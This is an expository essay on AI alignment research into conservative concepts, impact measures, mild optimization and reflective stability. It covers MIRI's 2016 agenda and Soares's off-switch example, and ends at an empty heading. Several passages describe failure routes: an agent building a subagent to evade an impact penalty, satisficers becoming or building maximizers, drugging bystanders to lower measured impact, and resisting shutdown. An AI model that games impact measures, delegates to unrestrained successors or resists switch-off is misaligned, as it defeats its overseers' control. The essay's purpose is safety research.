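Conservatism starts from the fact that a few examples fit many rules. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category of numbers and 4, 14 and 28 do not, the rule could be "all odd numbers", but that also admits −1 and 9^999, which have little else in common with the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" adds only five new members, and "primes from 3 to 19" adds three. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" adds none, but it just lists the examples and is not a simple rule. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* defines a conservative concept as one that is simple and admits as few things as possible.

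The same page gives the example of an AI asked to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If its designers included a burrito with botulinum toxin among the bad examples, the AI might learn to avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they added ricin, it might still use radioactive iodine. An AI that looks for the simplest rule has no reason to exclude a poison until an example requires it to.

A conservative AI would look for a narrow rule that fits the good burritos it has seen. None of them contained poison, so a poisoned burrito should fall outside the rule even though nobody mentioned poison. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves rather than to pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look like a safe one.

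One reader asked whether this was just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid them. The examples may be ambiguous in ways that their designers haven't noticed, so the AI may have no information about which of its positives are false. It can cope with that by staying very close to the known good examples.

An AI's concept can stay too close to its training examples. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing an AI detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then telling it to make a screwdriver. If its concept is too simple, it may produce an extremely small one, which is cheap and easy to make. If its concept is as narrow as possible, only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers count. The AI can't copy any of them as precisely as the scans record them, so it reports that it can't make a screwdriver.

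The designers might relax the standard and accept any object that a second AI cannot tell apart from the examples. But detecting a difference is often easier than removing it, and the first AI may fail simply because it has no paint in the right shade. Taylor and colleagues wanted the AI to make "a pretty average screwdriver", and were unsure whether any natural boundary separated the concept that is too simple from the one that is too narrow.

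Conservatism also applies to plans. To make a burrito, an AI that prefers ordinary plans would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling the burrito with microscopic machines. In a computer game where human players walk, it would move a box by walking, even if it could fly. If an unusual step seems much better, the AI could flag it and ask a user before taking it.

Ordinary methods can still do great harm. Arbital's example is Hibbard's proposal for an AI that makes people smile. A conservative version would count only smiles on real human heads, so it would not make microscopic smiley faces. It might still give people heroin and breed more people to smile. Each step would have a precedent, and conservatism does not limit how far the AI goes.

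### Whether the properties complement one another

According to Arbital, an AI with a small, achievable goal, a penalty on impact and a mild way of optimizing looks much more like one that would paint the car pink and stop. To see how far this is true, suppose an AI can choose from three plans, with scores invented for this example, and that its impact measure has a flaw. The measure counts people's surprise at the pink car as an impact, but not what the AI does to prevent that surprise.

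| Plan | Chance of a pink car | Measured impact | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a painter | 0.97 | 5 | Almost none |
| Hire a painter and drug the neighbours so that they don't notice | 0.97 | 1 | Serious |
| Release machines that copy themselves | 0.9999 | 1,000,000 | Catastrophic |

A maximizer with no impact measure releases the machines. If the designers require a 0.95 chance of success and tell the AI to minimize the measured impact, it drugs the neighbours. A mild AI with no impact measure accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, so it might choose any of the three. It may well choose the machines, because a vast plan can be easy for a sufficiently capable AI.

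Now suppose that the AI accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success and a measured impact of no more than 10. The impact limit rules out the machines. Both of the other plans pass, but the AI no longer has reason to prefer the drug plan, since a score of 5 is good enough. Mildness therefore reduces the optimization pressure on a flawed impact measure.

The protection is only partial, because the AI may still choose the drugs. Conservatism removes that possibility, since drugging the neighbours is not a normal part of painting cars. Arbital describes a similar, larger case in which a flawed impact measure allows a plan to turn all matter within reach into pink cars. Some steps, such as taking stars apart for materials, would be too unlike the AI's examples for a conservative planner to take automatically.

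So the properties complement one another, at least when there are only three plans to choose from. A powerful AI can consider far more plans, and some may pass every limit and still be terrible. Adding another limit makes such plans rarer but doesn't stop the AI from looking for them. Only mildness weakens the search, so the other three properties depend on it more than they depend on one another.

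Mild optimization also depends on the other approaches. In Arbital's list of open problems, part of the mild optimization problem is to describe an AI that doesn't try so hard that it finds every loophole in a definition of low impact. Such mildness is useful only if the definition is already good enough that an AI that isn't looking for loopholes will rarely find one by accident.

All four may also share one difficulty, since each depends on things that the person giving the order would think too obvious to mention. A designer of an impact measure has to know which consequences the user intended. A new burrito differs from the old ones in the position of every grain of rice, so a conservative AI has to know which differences matter. A mild AI has to know what is good enough for the task, since a 97% chance of success is plenty for a paint job but far too low for shutting down a reactor.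 Even a limited task needs some account of when it is finished.

Even if that difficulty were solved, an AI with a perfect list of unwanted side effects might still go to absurd lengths to make each of them a little less likely. Low impact can be part of an AI's utility function, while mildness is part of how the AI chooses. This difference matters a great deal when an AI builds or becomes another AI.

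### How a subagent gets around an impact measure

Armstrong later used a second AI to get around attainable utility preservation, an impact measure from Alexander Turner that avoids many of the problems on Arbital's list. *Towards a New Impact Measure* treats impact as a change in what an agent is able to achieve. Making one paperclip has a low impact because the agent can still do nearly everything it could do before, whereas turning the planet into paperclips would take away many of its options.

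Turner's agent has a main goal and a set of n auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with human values. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. In a simple version, the penalty for a is the average change compared with doing nothing:

penalty(a) = (1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

Money, computers and control over other people help with almost any goal, so acquiring them raises many of these values at once and brings a large penalty. Breaking something valuable lowers many of them and also brings a large penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) groups Turner's measure with its own, which penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach various states of the world. Both compare what is possible now with what would have been possible from a baseline.

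*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes Armstrong's attack, in which the agent builds a subagent, a second agent that works on its behalf. The subagent pursues the main goal with as much power as it can get. It also interferes with the first agent, for example by holding it in place, to keep that agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals at the level it would have had if it had done nothing. The penalty depends only on the first agent's abilities, so it stays close to zero while the subagent takes over whatever it needs.

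The measure was meant to stop the agent from gaining power, but the agent has found a way to gain power that the formula doesn't register. This is the same sort of failure as the house with its owner locked out, though the formula is much better and the plan more elaborate.

Turner responded by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own main goal. If a subagent then keeps the agent's ability to achieve that goal at the level of doing nothing, the agent can gain no more from the plan than from doing nothing, so it should no longer have a reason to use the trick. This deals with this particular subagent, but Armstrong, who had spent a long time building and breaking impact measures, felt that they all failed for the same reason, which he could not identify.

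Mildness would help against such an attack only if the plan were hard to find. An agent looking for a good enough plan is unlikely to devise one in which its own helper restrains it. But handing the job to another agent is not an obscure idea in general, and may be among the easiest plans available.

### Christiano's proposal to learn the properties from people

Christiano wanted the AI to learn nearly all of this from human judgments, and he set out his argument in his comments on LessWrong's copy of *Low impact*. Suppose an AI can't learn which changes are important, because that depends on human values, but can learn which changes are big. If 1% of big changes are important, the AI can predict that any big change has a 1% chance of being important, and can avoid it or ask about it. It has then used the idea of impact without anyone having to define it, so it should do at least as well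 as an AI given an impact measure in advance.

He had practical reasons as well. Learning had a much better record in AI than solutions worked out by hand, and it would fit into existing systems without major design changes. He also thought low impact was unlikely to have a clean definition, and cited the difficulties on Yudkowsky's own page as evidence.

Yudkowsky answered that asking people about every doubtful change would overwhelm them. In his example, ten people each make 40 quick checks a day, for a total of 400. If the AI were so unsure that it ranked the catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of concerns, nobody would check it. He also feared that a learned concept of impact might work on familiar cases but fail on a strange one, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If researchers understood what low impact consists of, they would have more reason to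 trust the AI when its options expanded.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar argument about burritos. Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should consider the various things "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky replied that this could still lead to an extreme. If the bad examples were stale and the good ones fresh, the AI might make something far fresher than any normal burrito. It might also learn how people recognize burritos and design a weird object that makes them feel completely certain it is one. He conceded that an AI with enough hypotheses about what people meant might be conservative anyway.

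Christiano accepted part of this. In another comment, he said he felt "hopeless" about getting an AI to extend the concept correctly from examples alone. He hoped instead to use a judge, a process that people could actually run to decide whether something is a burrito. An AI that earned its reward from a good judge would learn to stick to objects that are definitely burritos, without anyone having to program conservatism into it.

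The judge would have to be hard to fool, so Christiano wanted it to be somewhat more capable than the AI it judged. He thought this might be practical. If the judge checks only 1% of cases, it can use 50 times as much computing power on each one and still use only half as much overall as the AI that makes the burritos. It could also examine each step of a plan before the AI carries it out, and study the AI's internal computation. Christiano still called this the biggest open problem for his approach, because the AI might think of a trick that never occurs to the judge.

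Christiano gave an example of such a trick. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn had told him about a robot that learned from demonstrations, probably of someone putting a block into a slot. The researchers trained it to recognize success and then to produce whatever it would recognize as success. The robot placed the block so that it appeared to be in the slot on camera but was actually far away. Christiano believed that the researchers had solved the problem by also giving the robot the positions of its own joints.

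The story gives each of them some support. The robot exploited a learned standard, as Yudkowsky feared, and better information fixed the problem, as Christiano hoped. But the researchers could see where the block was, and Yudkowsky worried about systems whose mistakes people could not see.

Their longest disagreement was about Christiano's claim that a safe genie would stay safe if it mostly predicted its instructions instead of asking for them, as long as it predicted well. Yudkowsky (2015) agreed, provided nothing else changed, but argued that a person who answers the hundredth question without having lived through the previous 99 may answer it differently.

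He also argued that a prediction can be reasonable and still disastrously wrong. In one of his examples on Arbital, a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, but it contains white ones. The person finds the mistake absurd, although nothing in the AI's data suggested white balls. In another example, a person would say something vital about once in every 100 rounds of instructions. The AI's best guess for any one round is that the person won't say it, so if the AI always goes with its best guess, it never hears the remark that would have prevented a disaster.

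Yudkowsky thought that low impact might be much easier to teach than all of human judgment, because an AI could make a burrito with few side effects without knowing what people think about the long-term consequences of machines making burritos. Christiano did not believe that the AI could do even that without predicting its user about as well. Neither persuaded the other, though Yudkowsky said he had no objection to trying both approaches in parallel.

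## Why mildness must survive self-modification and delegation

A satisficer that needs a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car could build and run a second AI that maximizes that chance. The second AI would almost certainly succeed, so this plan would satisfy the first AI's rule. An AI must therefore stay mild when it can change itself, and anything it builds must be mild too. Arbital describes this as the key subproblem in mild optimization.

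### Approving of a rule and insisting on it

A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of building another agent that decides the same way. It is reflectively stable if the agent would build only agents that do. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives satisficing as an example that is consistent but not stable. A satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximizer, because it expects both to reach its threshold. Maximizing paperclips is normally stable, because an agent that wanted anything else would make fewer of them.

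Maximizing tends to be more stable under self-modification than satisficing, but a property's stability is not evidence that it is good. A maximizer refuses to become a satisficer because it expects to lose utility, while a satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximizer. Over many rounds of redesign, a mild AI could easily become a maximizer and would be unlikely to change back.

Stuart Armstrong traced this to the difference between > and ≥ in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). A maximizer chooses plan p over plan q if p has the higher expected utility, in which case p also does at least as well as q by the satisficer's pass-or-fail standard. A satisficer can therefore always choose as a maximizer would without violating its own standard, but the reverse is not true.

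### Armstrong's argument and the game show

Armstrong had already made the main argument in October 2011, in a short LessWrong post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. For any utility function U, he argued,

E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U).

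This holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allowed one exception, for cases where others penalize an agent just for being a maximizer. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self, which is easier if rewriting itself is simple. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find an exceedingly good way to ban this self-modification, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

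The title is stronger than the argument supports. One reader asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not. But if both would meet it, the satisficer has no preference, and whether it becomes a maximizer depends on how it breaks ties.

A reader called BruceyB found a case where a satisficer does need to change. Sally, who has a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, because that meets her target. Before the toss, her prospects are:

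- as a satisficer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximizer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only a maximizer reaches the target, so Sally rewrites herself as one. She could avoid this by choosing a complete strategy before the toss and sticking to it, but she would then turn down the 9 paperclips as a maximizer would. The example depends on a target that only the best strategy can reach. With a target of 8.5, Sally could have stayed as she was.

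It also complicates Arbital's description of satisficers as reflectively consistent. Armstrong wrote in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) that they don't always have even this property, because a satisficer will sometimes prefer to become a maximizer. The two accounts are compatible if Arbital's applies only when a satisficing successor would reach the threshold. Sally can't approve of her own rule because she expects it to fall short of the threshold.

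Several readers thought the trouble came from Armstrong's definition. One wanted to put the target inside the utility function, so that utility stops rising at 9 paperclips. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximizer with a capped utility function, and the two agreed that Armstrong's kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer, while the reader's kind already is one. Armstrong had also tried to define an agent that must keep meeting its target. Such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its estimate could not fall without new information.

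### Delegating the work to something less mild

Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer prevented from changing its own code could still build a separate maximizer to gather resources, which might keep running after the satisficer had met its goal. It could also build a self-replicating paperclip machine, which would be far less intelligent than a maximizer but still extremely dangerous. According to *Embedded Agency*, building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time, because an agent's future self is just another part of the world that its actions affect.

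Delegation can be much simpler than building another AI. Arbital's example is a thermostat, which keeps one part of the world at a particular temperature. Installing one adds a little optimization to the world without creating anything that plans. A mild AI should be free to install a thermostat, but many such devices together could exert a great deal of control.

The same thing can happen inside a single step of reasoning. Suppose the AI drafts twenty messages asking the car's owner for permission to paint it, and scores each by how likely the owner is to agree. It could send any message with a good score, or the one with the highest score. Either rule takes about one line of code, but the top message is more likely to be manipulative. An AI that sends the top message is maximizing in this step, even if it still satisfices when choosing whole plans.

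Yudkowsky objects to defining mildness as limited effort because a sufficiently clever and lazy person would at some point build an AI to do their work, which takes only a bounded amount of effort. If an AI can write a maximizer in an hour, a two-hour limit on its own thinking won't stop it. The limit may even make matters worse by ruling out slower, ordinary methods and leaving delegation as the easiest plan that works.

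Arbital therefore applies the standard to whatever the AI builds. If θ stands for how hard the AI may optimize, building a maximizer should never count as θ-mild, even if building one is easy, but building another θ-mild AI might count. Optimization by daemons, Arbital's term for optimizing processes that arise inside the AI or in its surroundings, should also count toward the total, even when the daemons are an easily produced side effect.

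This requires a measure of optimization that the AI can apply to programs, machines and other agents before it creates them. Computing time and effort don't work as measures, for the reason just given. The measure must also apply to groups, so that the AI can tell whether a thousand θ-mild helpers are still θ-mild together.

Giving every successor the same setting may not preserve mildness either. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds another with the same q, and the new one takes its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution. If both rank actions in the same way, the second will choose from the top 1% of the top 1%, or the best ten-thousandth of the original distribution. A third would choose from the best millionth. Each looks as mild as the one before it, so mildness needs to be measured against a base distribution that stays fixed across generations.

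### The search for a stable rule

Armstrong found a kind of agent that doesn't generally turn into a maximizer. It tries to keep expected utility within a range, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting. Suppose three options are worth 0, 5 and 10, one of them will be removed at random, and the agent wants an average between 4 and 6. Always taking the better remaining option gives an average of 8.3, and always taking the worse one gives 1.7. The agent can get an average of 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. These choices can't be turned into a ranking because they are circular.

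Such an agent may also do better by staying ignorant. If it wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, it should avoid watching a video that would show whether the claim is true. Armstrong called the design highly unstable and expected the agent to rewrite itself into something else very quickly. The design also isn't mild, since the agent could still seize the paint factories and hold a lottery to bring the average down.

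A theorem in the online post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* suggests why a better rule is hard to find. In it, a leader must choose a successor before knowing what situation the successor will face. The leader's choices depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes each option leads to. The leader is stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every situation, the leader chooses a successor who gives those results. With finite numbers of options and outcomes, only expected utility maximizers are stable.

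The proof relies on this leader seeing only probabilities. For any such leader that isn't a maximizer, there are two line-ups of candidates with identical lists of probabilities, where the leader's double is first in one and second in the other. The leader has to make the same choice both times, so it fails to choose its double at least once. A maximizer never has this problem, because no candidate on the list can have a higher expected utility than its double.

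If the theorem is correct, an AI that judges plans only by their results can be stable in this sense only if it is a maximizer. A stable mild AI would have to care how a plan gets its results, for instance whether it involves building a maximizer, or count the method as one of the results. This is in effect the θ requirement. The theorem came with a caution that its set-up is an idealization. Real agents have to work out the probabilities for themselves, and people rarely choose their own successors.

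Positive results about agents trusting their successors have so far done little to show that mildness would survive. According to *Embedded Agency*, early proofs of such trust covered only limited procedures such as satisficing, and they don't give a satisficer a reason to reject a maximizer. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches newer results for agents that maximize expected utility. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong had already called the stability of such agents "almost a theorem", subject to a long list of conditions, including that no other agent cares how the maximizer works inside.

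Yudkowsky treated the search for a stable mild rule as part of a broader problem. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes this problem as finding a decision rule that suits an AI with limited computing power and is at least reflectively consistent, and preferably reflectively stable. Maximizing doesn't qualify, because no real system can calculate the expected utility of every possible action. Meliorizing, which means keeping the current policy until a better one is found, is practical and reflectively consistent. But it may not be stable, because a meliorizer may decide that its next improvement is to become a maximizer.

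Besides being unstable, satisficing allows an AI to waste utility. Suppose policy X has an expected utility of 0.98, policy Y has an expected utility of 0, and the threshold is 0.95. The AI may then follow Y about 3% of the time, since 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95. Yudkowsky thought people would be disturbed to see an otherwise well-designed AI waste utility like this. He also wanted a mild AI to have a setting for how hard it optimizes that would stay where the designers put it. Such an AI has to forgo some improvements without being careless about the task, and none of the three rules distinguishes between the two.

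### How far quantilizers escape the problem

According to Arbital, quantilizers make some progress because they are less prone than satisficers to become or build maximizers. The 1/q limit on raising an action's probability applies here too. If building a maximizer has a base probability of 0.00001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer will build one with a probability of at most 0.001. The probability may well reach that limit, because building a maximizer of the quantilizer's own utility function would rank very high among its options. The table shows how the limit changes with the base distribution.

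| Base probability of building a maximizer | Highest probability with q = 0.1 | Highest probability with q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

Even the smallest of these risks adds up if the AI faces it repeatedly. If each choice has a 0.001 probability of producing a maximizer, an AI that makes 1,000 independent choices has about a 63% chance of building at least one. A single failure matters because the maximizer will resist being made mild again.

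The bottom row is plausible if the base distribution comes from software engineers, who often train models or run programs that search for the best solution. Most of those programs are too narrow to be dangerous. To find out how often the base distribution includes a dangerous program, designers would need to know how strong an optimizer each action creates, which again requires a measure of optimization.

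*Embedded Agency* is less hopeful than Arbital and considers quantilizing unlikely to preserve itself, since a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both views can be right. If people seldom build maximizers, a quantilizer will seldom build one, but people seldom build quantilizers either, so its successor will probably be something else. Any protection comes from the base distribution, and the quantilizer itself has no preference for staying mild. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency* and had worked on a recursive version of quantilization, later wrote in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that he was beginning to suspect quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

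### Fixed algorithms

Arbital describes one exception, an AI built entirely from fixed algorithms that its designers understand and that definitely don't maximize. The AI would have to do all its thinking locally, and nothing it set up in the world, including any conditional step in its plans, could be more complicated than a pocket calculator. It would then have no way to create a stronger optimizer.

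An AI like that might manage to hire a painter, but it could not write a program to simulate a drug, design a laboratory robot or improve its own methods. It would therefore be of little use for the few very important tasks that Yudkowsky had in mind for a Task AGI. Its designers would also have to understand every algorithm in it. Developers of large neural networks know the training procedure but only partly understand the steps the trained network goes through.

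A looser ban would penalize only changes to the AI's own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) points out that some changes are useful, such as those that make a program run faster while it behaves in essentially the same way. A penalty on every change would block these too, and it may be hard to write one that exempts only them. Such a penalty would also not prevent delegation.

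### Doubts about trained systems

Yudkowsky conceded that this problem would be hard to demonstrate with the machine learning of the time, or even in a toy example, so he recommended mathematical analysis of agents with unlimited computing power instead. Christiano's proposal on Arbital to have an AI learn such things from human judgments also applies here, because the AI could learn to reject a plan to build a maximizer if people would reject it. But, as Yudkowsky feared, the first serious test of that lesson might come when the AI could already build something dangerous.

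Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for evidence of reflective stability problems in language models. They noted that these problems were not obviously present in current models, and that training with human feedback had made progress without attempting to solve them. The problems might not appear before AI can take over alignment research.

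An AI on a long project has a stack of goals, from its overall aim down to the step it is working on. To do well, it must notice when a step no longer makes sense and return to a higher goal. The better it gets at this, the more readily it will reconsider any goal, however high, if doing so would change what it does next. It could therefore reconsider and drop an instruction to stop at "good enough".

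To see whether models were moving in that direction, Lucassen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations by factoring, switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the work at intervals to ask whether switching would be wise. GPT-4 recommended switching more often just before it actually switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. The result is weaker than it looks because two of the published transcripts contain equations that were meant to be impossible to factor but factor easily, such as 2x² − 32x + 78 = 2(x − 13)(x − 3). The answers also varied noticeably with the wording of the question.

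In another experiment, the researchers asked each model which card it would rather have from every pair in a set of six cards from the card game Dominion, and looked for circular preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer of these than GPT-3.5-turbo, and always chose to remove one when the researchers pointed it out. This might mean that more capable models are settling into stable preferences that still leave people in control, or that they are losing inconsistencies that had kept them easy to correct. Lucassen and colleagues could not tell which, and called their results very preliminary.

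Both models are old, and neither experiment was about mildness. A more direct test would give a model a task with a clear standard for "good enough" and a choice between doing the work itself and starting a program that searches for the best possible result. This is much easier to set up now than when Yudkowsky wrote his page, because language models can write and run code.

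## The 2016 machine learning agenda and MIRI's change of course

In 2016 MIRI planned to study mild optimization in machine learning systems. That July it announced *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, and expected to spend about half its research time on it. The other half would go to its 2014 agenda on the theory of reasoning and decision-making. A year later, Taylor and LaVictoire had left MIRI.

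### Eight problems and a high standard

The assumptions behind the new agenda are clearest in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Taylor. She assumed that advanced AI would probably resemble more powerful versions of current machine learning systems, that it might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building a Task AGI was a good idea. She was not confident in all of these assumptions, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She hoped that a Task AGI would be enough to avert global catastrophes, which would give researchers more time to work on anything more ambitious.

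The agenda has eight topics. The examples below come from the agenda and from Taylor's talk.

| Topic | What the AI should do | A failure it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training examples don't settle a case, and ask | Learning to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead of Soviet tanks from American ones |
| Robust human imitation | Do a difficult task as a person would | Drawing a picture with inhuman details too subtle for a judge to notice |
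| Informed oversight | Help a supervisor assess its work | Getting a high mark for a plagiarized story |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue a state of the world, not a sensor reading | Putting a picture of a sandwich in front of the camera |
| Conservative concepts | Avoid edge cases | Making a toxic sandwich |
| Impact measures | Avoid large side effects | Damaging the biosphere with robotic laboratories while looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease |
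| Mild optimization | Stop when the goal is pretty well achieved | Using every available resource to make sure of a small order |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no default reason to deceive people or compete for resources | Preventing its operators from switching it off |

Ambiguity identification, imitation and oversight keep people involved in an AI's decisions. The other five topics are about making an AI more reliable when it acts alone. MIRI illustrated the difference with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while a conservative robot would assume they are not.

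Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work in systems far more capable than any that existed. A solution could not depend on the AI failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They had in mind guarantees as strong as one that the AI would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They also ruled out methods that work in theory but require too many resources to be practical.

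The conclusion of "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" groups conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimization together as ways to build highly advanced AI that can "fail gracefully" and that people can test and modify while it runs. If such an AI's goal is mistaken, the damage should be small enough for its operators to notice and repair. A maximizer with the same mistake may do too much damage too quickly. It also has a reason to hide the mistake, because operators who found it would change the goal.

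### Three ways to try too hard

The agenda's section on mild optimization begins with an AI that has to make paper clips and uses every resource and trick it can to make as many as physically possible. Another AI has to make only 1,000, and puts the same effort into making certain that it has made them and that its sensors are not faulty. A third is penalized for side effects, and does everything it can to stop bystanders from noticing it at work.

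Limiting the order to 1,000 does not make the AI stop, for the same reason as with the single pink car. If each count has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that two counts are both wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that three are all wrong is 1 in a million. The chance never reaches zero, so another count always helps a little. In the case of the bystanders, the penalty meant to restrain the AI has given it something else to optimize.

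Taylor and colleagues did not want an AI to look for a "maximally clever" plan when a simpler one would very probably do the job. They noted that many AI systems of the time were already mild, but only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder. This kind of mildness disappears as systems improve. It is also easy to mistake for good design, because an AI that can't find a better plan looks just like one designed not to search for one.

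Engineers already limited optimization in a few ways. Regularization adds a penalty, often for complexity, to the score that a system learns from, so that the system does not fit accidents in its training data. Early stopping ends training before the system fits that data as closely as it could, because beyond some point a closer fit makes it worse on new data. Game designers often restrict how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search, since the best chess programs are far stronger than any human. Taylor and colleagues saw this as a response to the hard-to-specify goal of challenging the player, but not too much.

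These precedents apply only in part. Engineers can choose when to stop training by testing the system on data it has not seen, and a game designer can watch people play, but a plan to cure cancer is harder to check. A chess program also can't act to restore its own search depth, whereas an AI that works in the world might find a way to get more computing power.

Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge in the agenda that it was not yet clear how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard, because it was unclear how to measure optimization. One related measure, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence, scores an agent by how well it would do across many environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Another, called empowerment, captures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to use such measures against excessive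 optimization. Neither measures how much optimization goes into a particular plan, which an AI would need to know before it could reject a plan to build a maximizer.

### The four proposals

Taylor and colleagues called mild optimization "a wide-open field of study" and suggested four directions for research.

One proposal was to penalize the AI for displaying high intelligence. The penalty was meant to produce an AI that achieves its goal quickly and wastes little, not simply a less intelligent AI, which may be slow and waste materials. This requires a way to measure intelligence, which nobody had. The AI would also still be maximizing its score minus the penalty, so a capable AI might find ways to appear less intelligent while working as hard as before.

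They also suggested building game environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that an agent could exploit through a particularly clever sequence of actions. An agent that learns from its score will switch to exploiting a glitch once it finds one, and will ignore the parts of the game that its programmers care about. Researchers could use these environments to look for designs that score well without using the glitches and that seem likely to do the same elsewhere.

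Another direction was to extend quantilization to tasks where the base distribution is hard to specify. Taylor had shown that quantilizing is the best strategy under certain assumptions about an adversary who decides which actions do hidden harm. The agenda suggests that suitable assumptions of this kind might make mildness part of an AI's goal. This might also help an AI stay mild when it modifies itself, because it usually has a reason to preserve its goal but not its way of choosing actions.

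The last proposal was to remove the AI's incentives to modify itself or to outsource computation to the physical world. Designers might then be able to adjust its abilities until it could achieve good-enough results and nothing more. Like many systems of 2016, it would be mild because it was weak, but it would have no reason to become stronger. Removing those incentives is another of the agenda's eight problems, so this approach to mildness depends on solving it.

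Yudkowsky wrote the agenda with three others, but its glitch games are hard to reconcile with his view on Arbital that mathematical analysis of agents with unlimited computing power was the main way forward. Researchers can run a game without first defining mildness, because they need only a score and a list of the glitches they have planted. But an agent that doesn't exploit a glitch may have failed to find it, and an ordinary game gives an agent no chance to build a maximizer. Mathematical analysis can cover an agent that finds every glitch and can build anything, but it requires a definition of mildness.

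### Soares's broom

In a talk at Google that MIRI published in 2017, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the reason for imagining unlimited computers. In the notes to *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he points out that people know how to play perfect chess on an arbitrarily large computer, by searching every possible line of play and working backwards from the ends. But Soares could not have used the same computer to make a smarter-than-human AI that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. Since more computing power would not help, he concluded that researchers were missing some basic understanding. He named mild optimization as one of the obstacles.

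The talk itself returns to the enchanted broomstick, with Mickey Mouse as its programmer. Mickey gives the broom this utility function:

U_broom = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty.

The broom's program looks through the available actions and chooses one with a high expected score. Soares called this step "sorta-argmax" because there may not be time to evaluate every action. Only the limits on its search keep the broom from being a perfect maximizer.

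Mickey cares about other things too. Soares gave him a score of −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and +0.2 if the result is funny, among many other terms. Suppose the cauldron is full with probability 0.999, and another hour of pouring would raise this to 0.9999 but flood the workshop. The extra hour adds 0.0009 to the broom's expected score, so the broom keeps pouring, even though this lowers Mickey's expected score by about 10.

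Soares added that a larger system with a limited goal can have the same problem if one of its parts maximizes something else, such as efficient use of memory. He linked three topics in the agenda to what Mickey wanted. Mild optimization would formalize not trying too hard, conservatism would cover avoiding absurd strategies, and impact measures would deal with large unforeseen consequences.

Like the car-painting maximizer, the broom has a reason to resist being switched off. Soares considered a button that switches the broom to a different utility function, U_suspend, which is 1 if the broom is suspended and 0 otherwise. The broom would then want to control the button, because one of the two goals will usually be easier than the other. To remove this preference, Mickey can add a constant θ to the broom's score whenever the button is on:

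θ = max E[U_normal | act] − max E[U_suspend | act].

U_normal is the original goal of filling the cauldron. If the broom's best plan for filling it has an expected score of 0.9 and its best plan for being suspended has an expected score of 1, θ is −0.1. The broom then expects a score of 0.9 whether the button is on or off, so it has no reason to tamper with the button. But it plans as if nobody will press the button. It would accept a software update that deleted the button's code, and it might build helpers that ignore the button.

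Soares said that nobody had found a way to combine the two functions while avoiding all these problems. This also affected the agenda's proposal about self-modification, because Taylor and colleagues had hoped that a method for making an AI indifferent to its off switch might also make it indifferent to how much computing power it has.

### Why work on the agenda stopped

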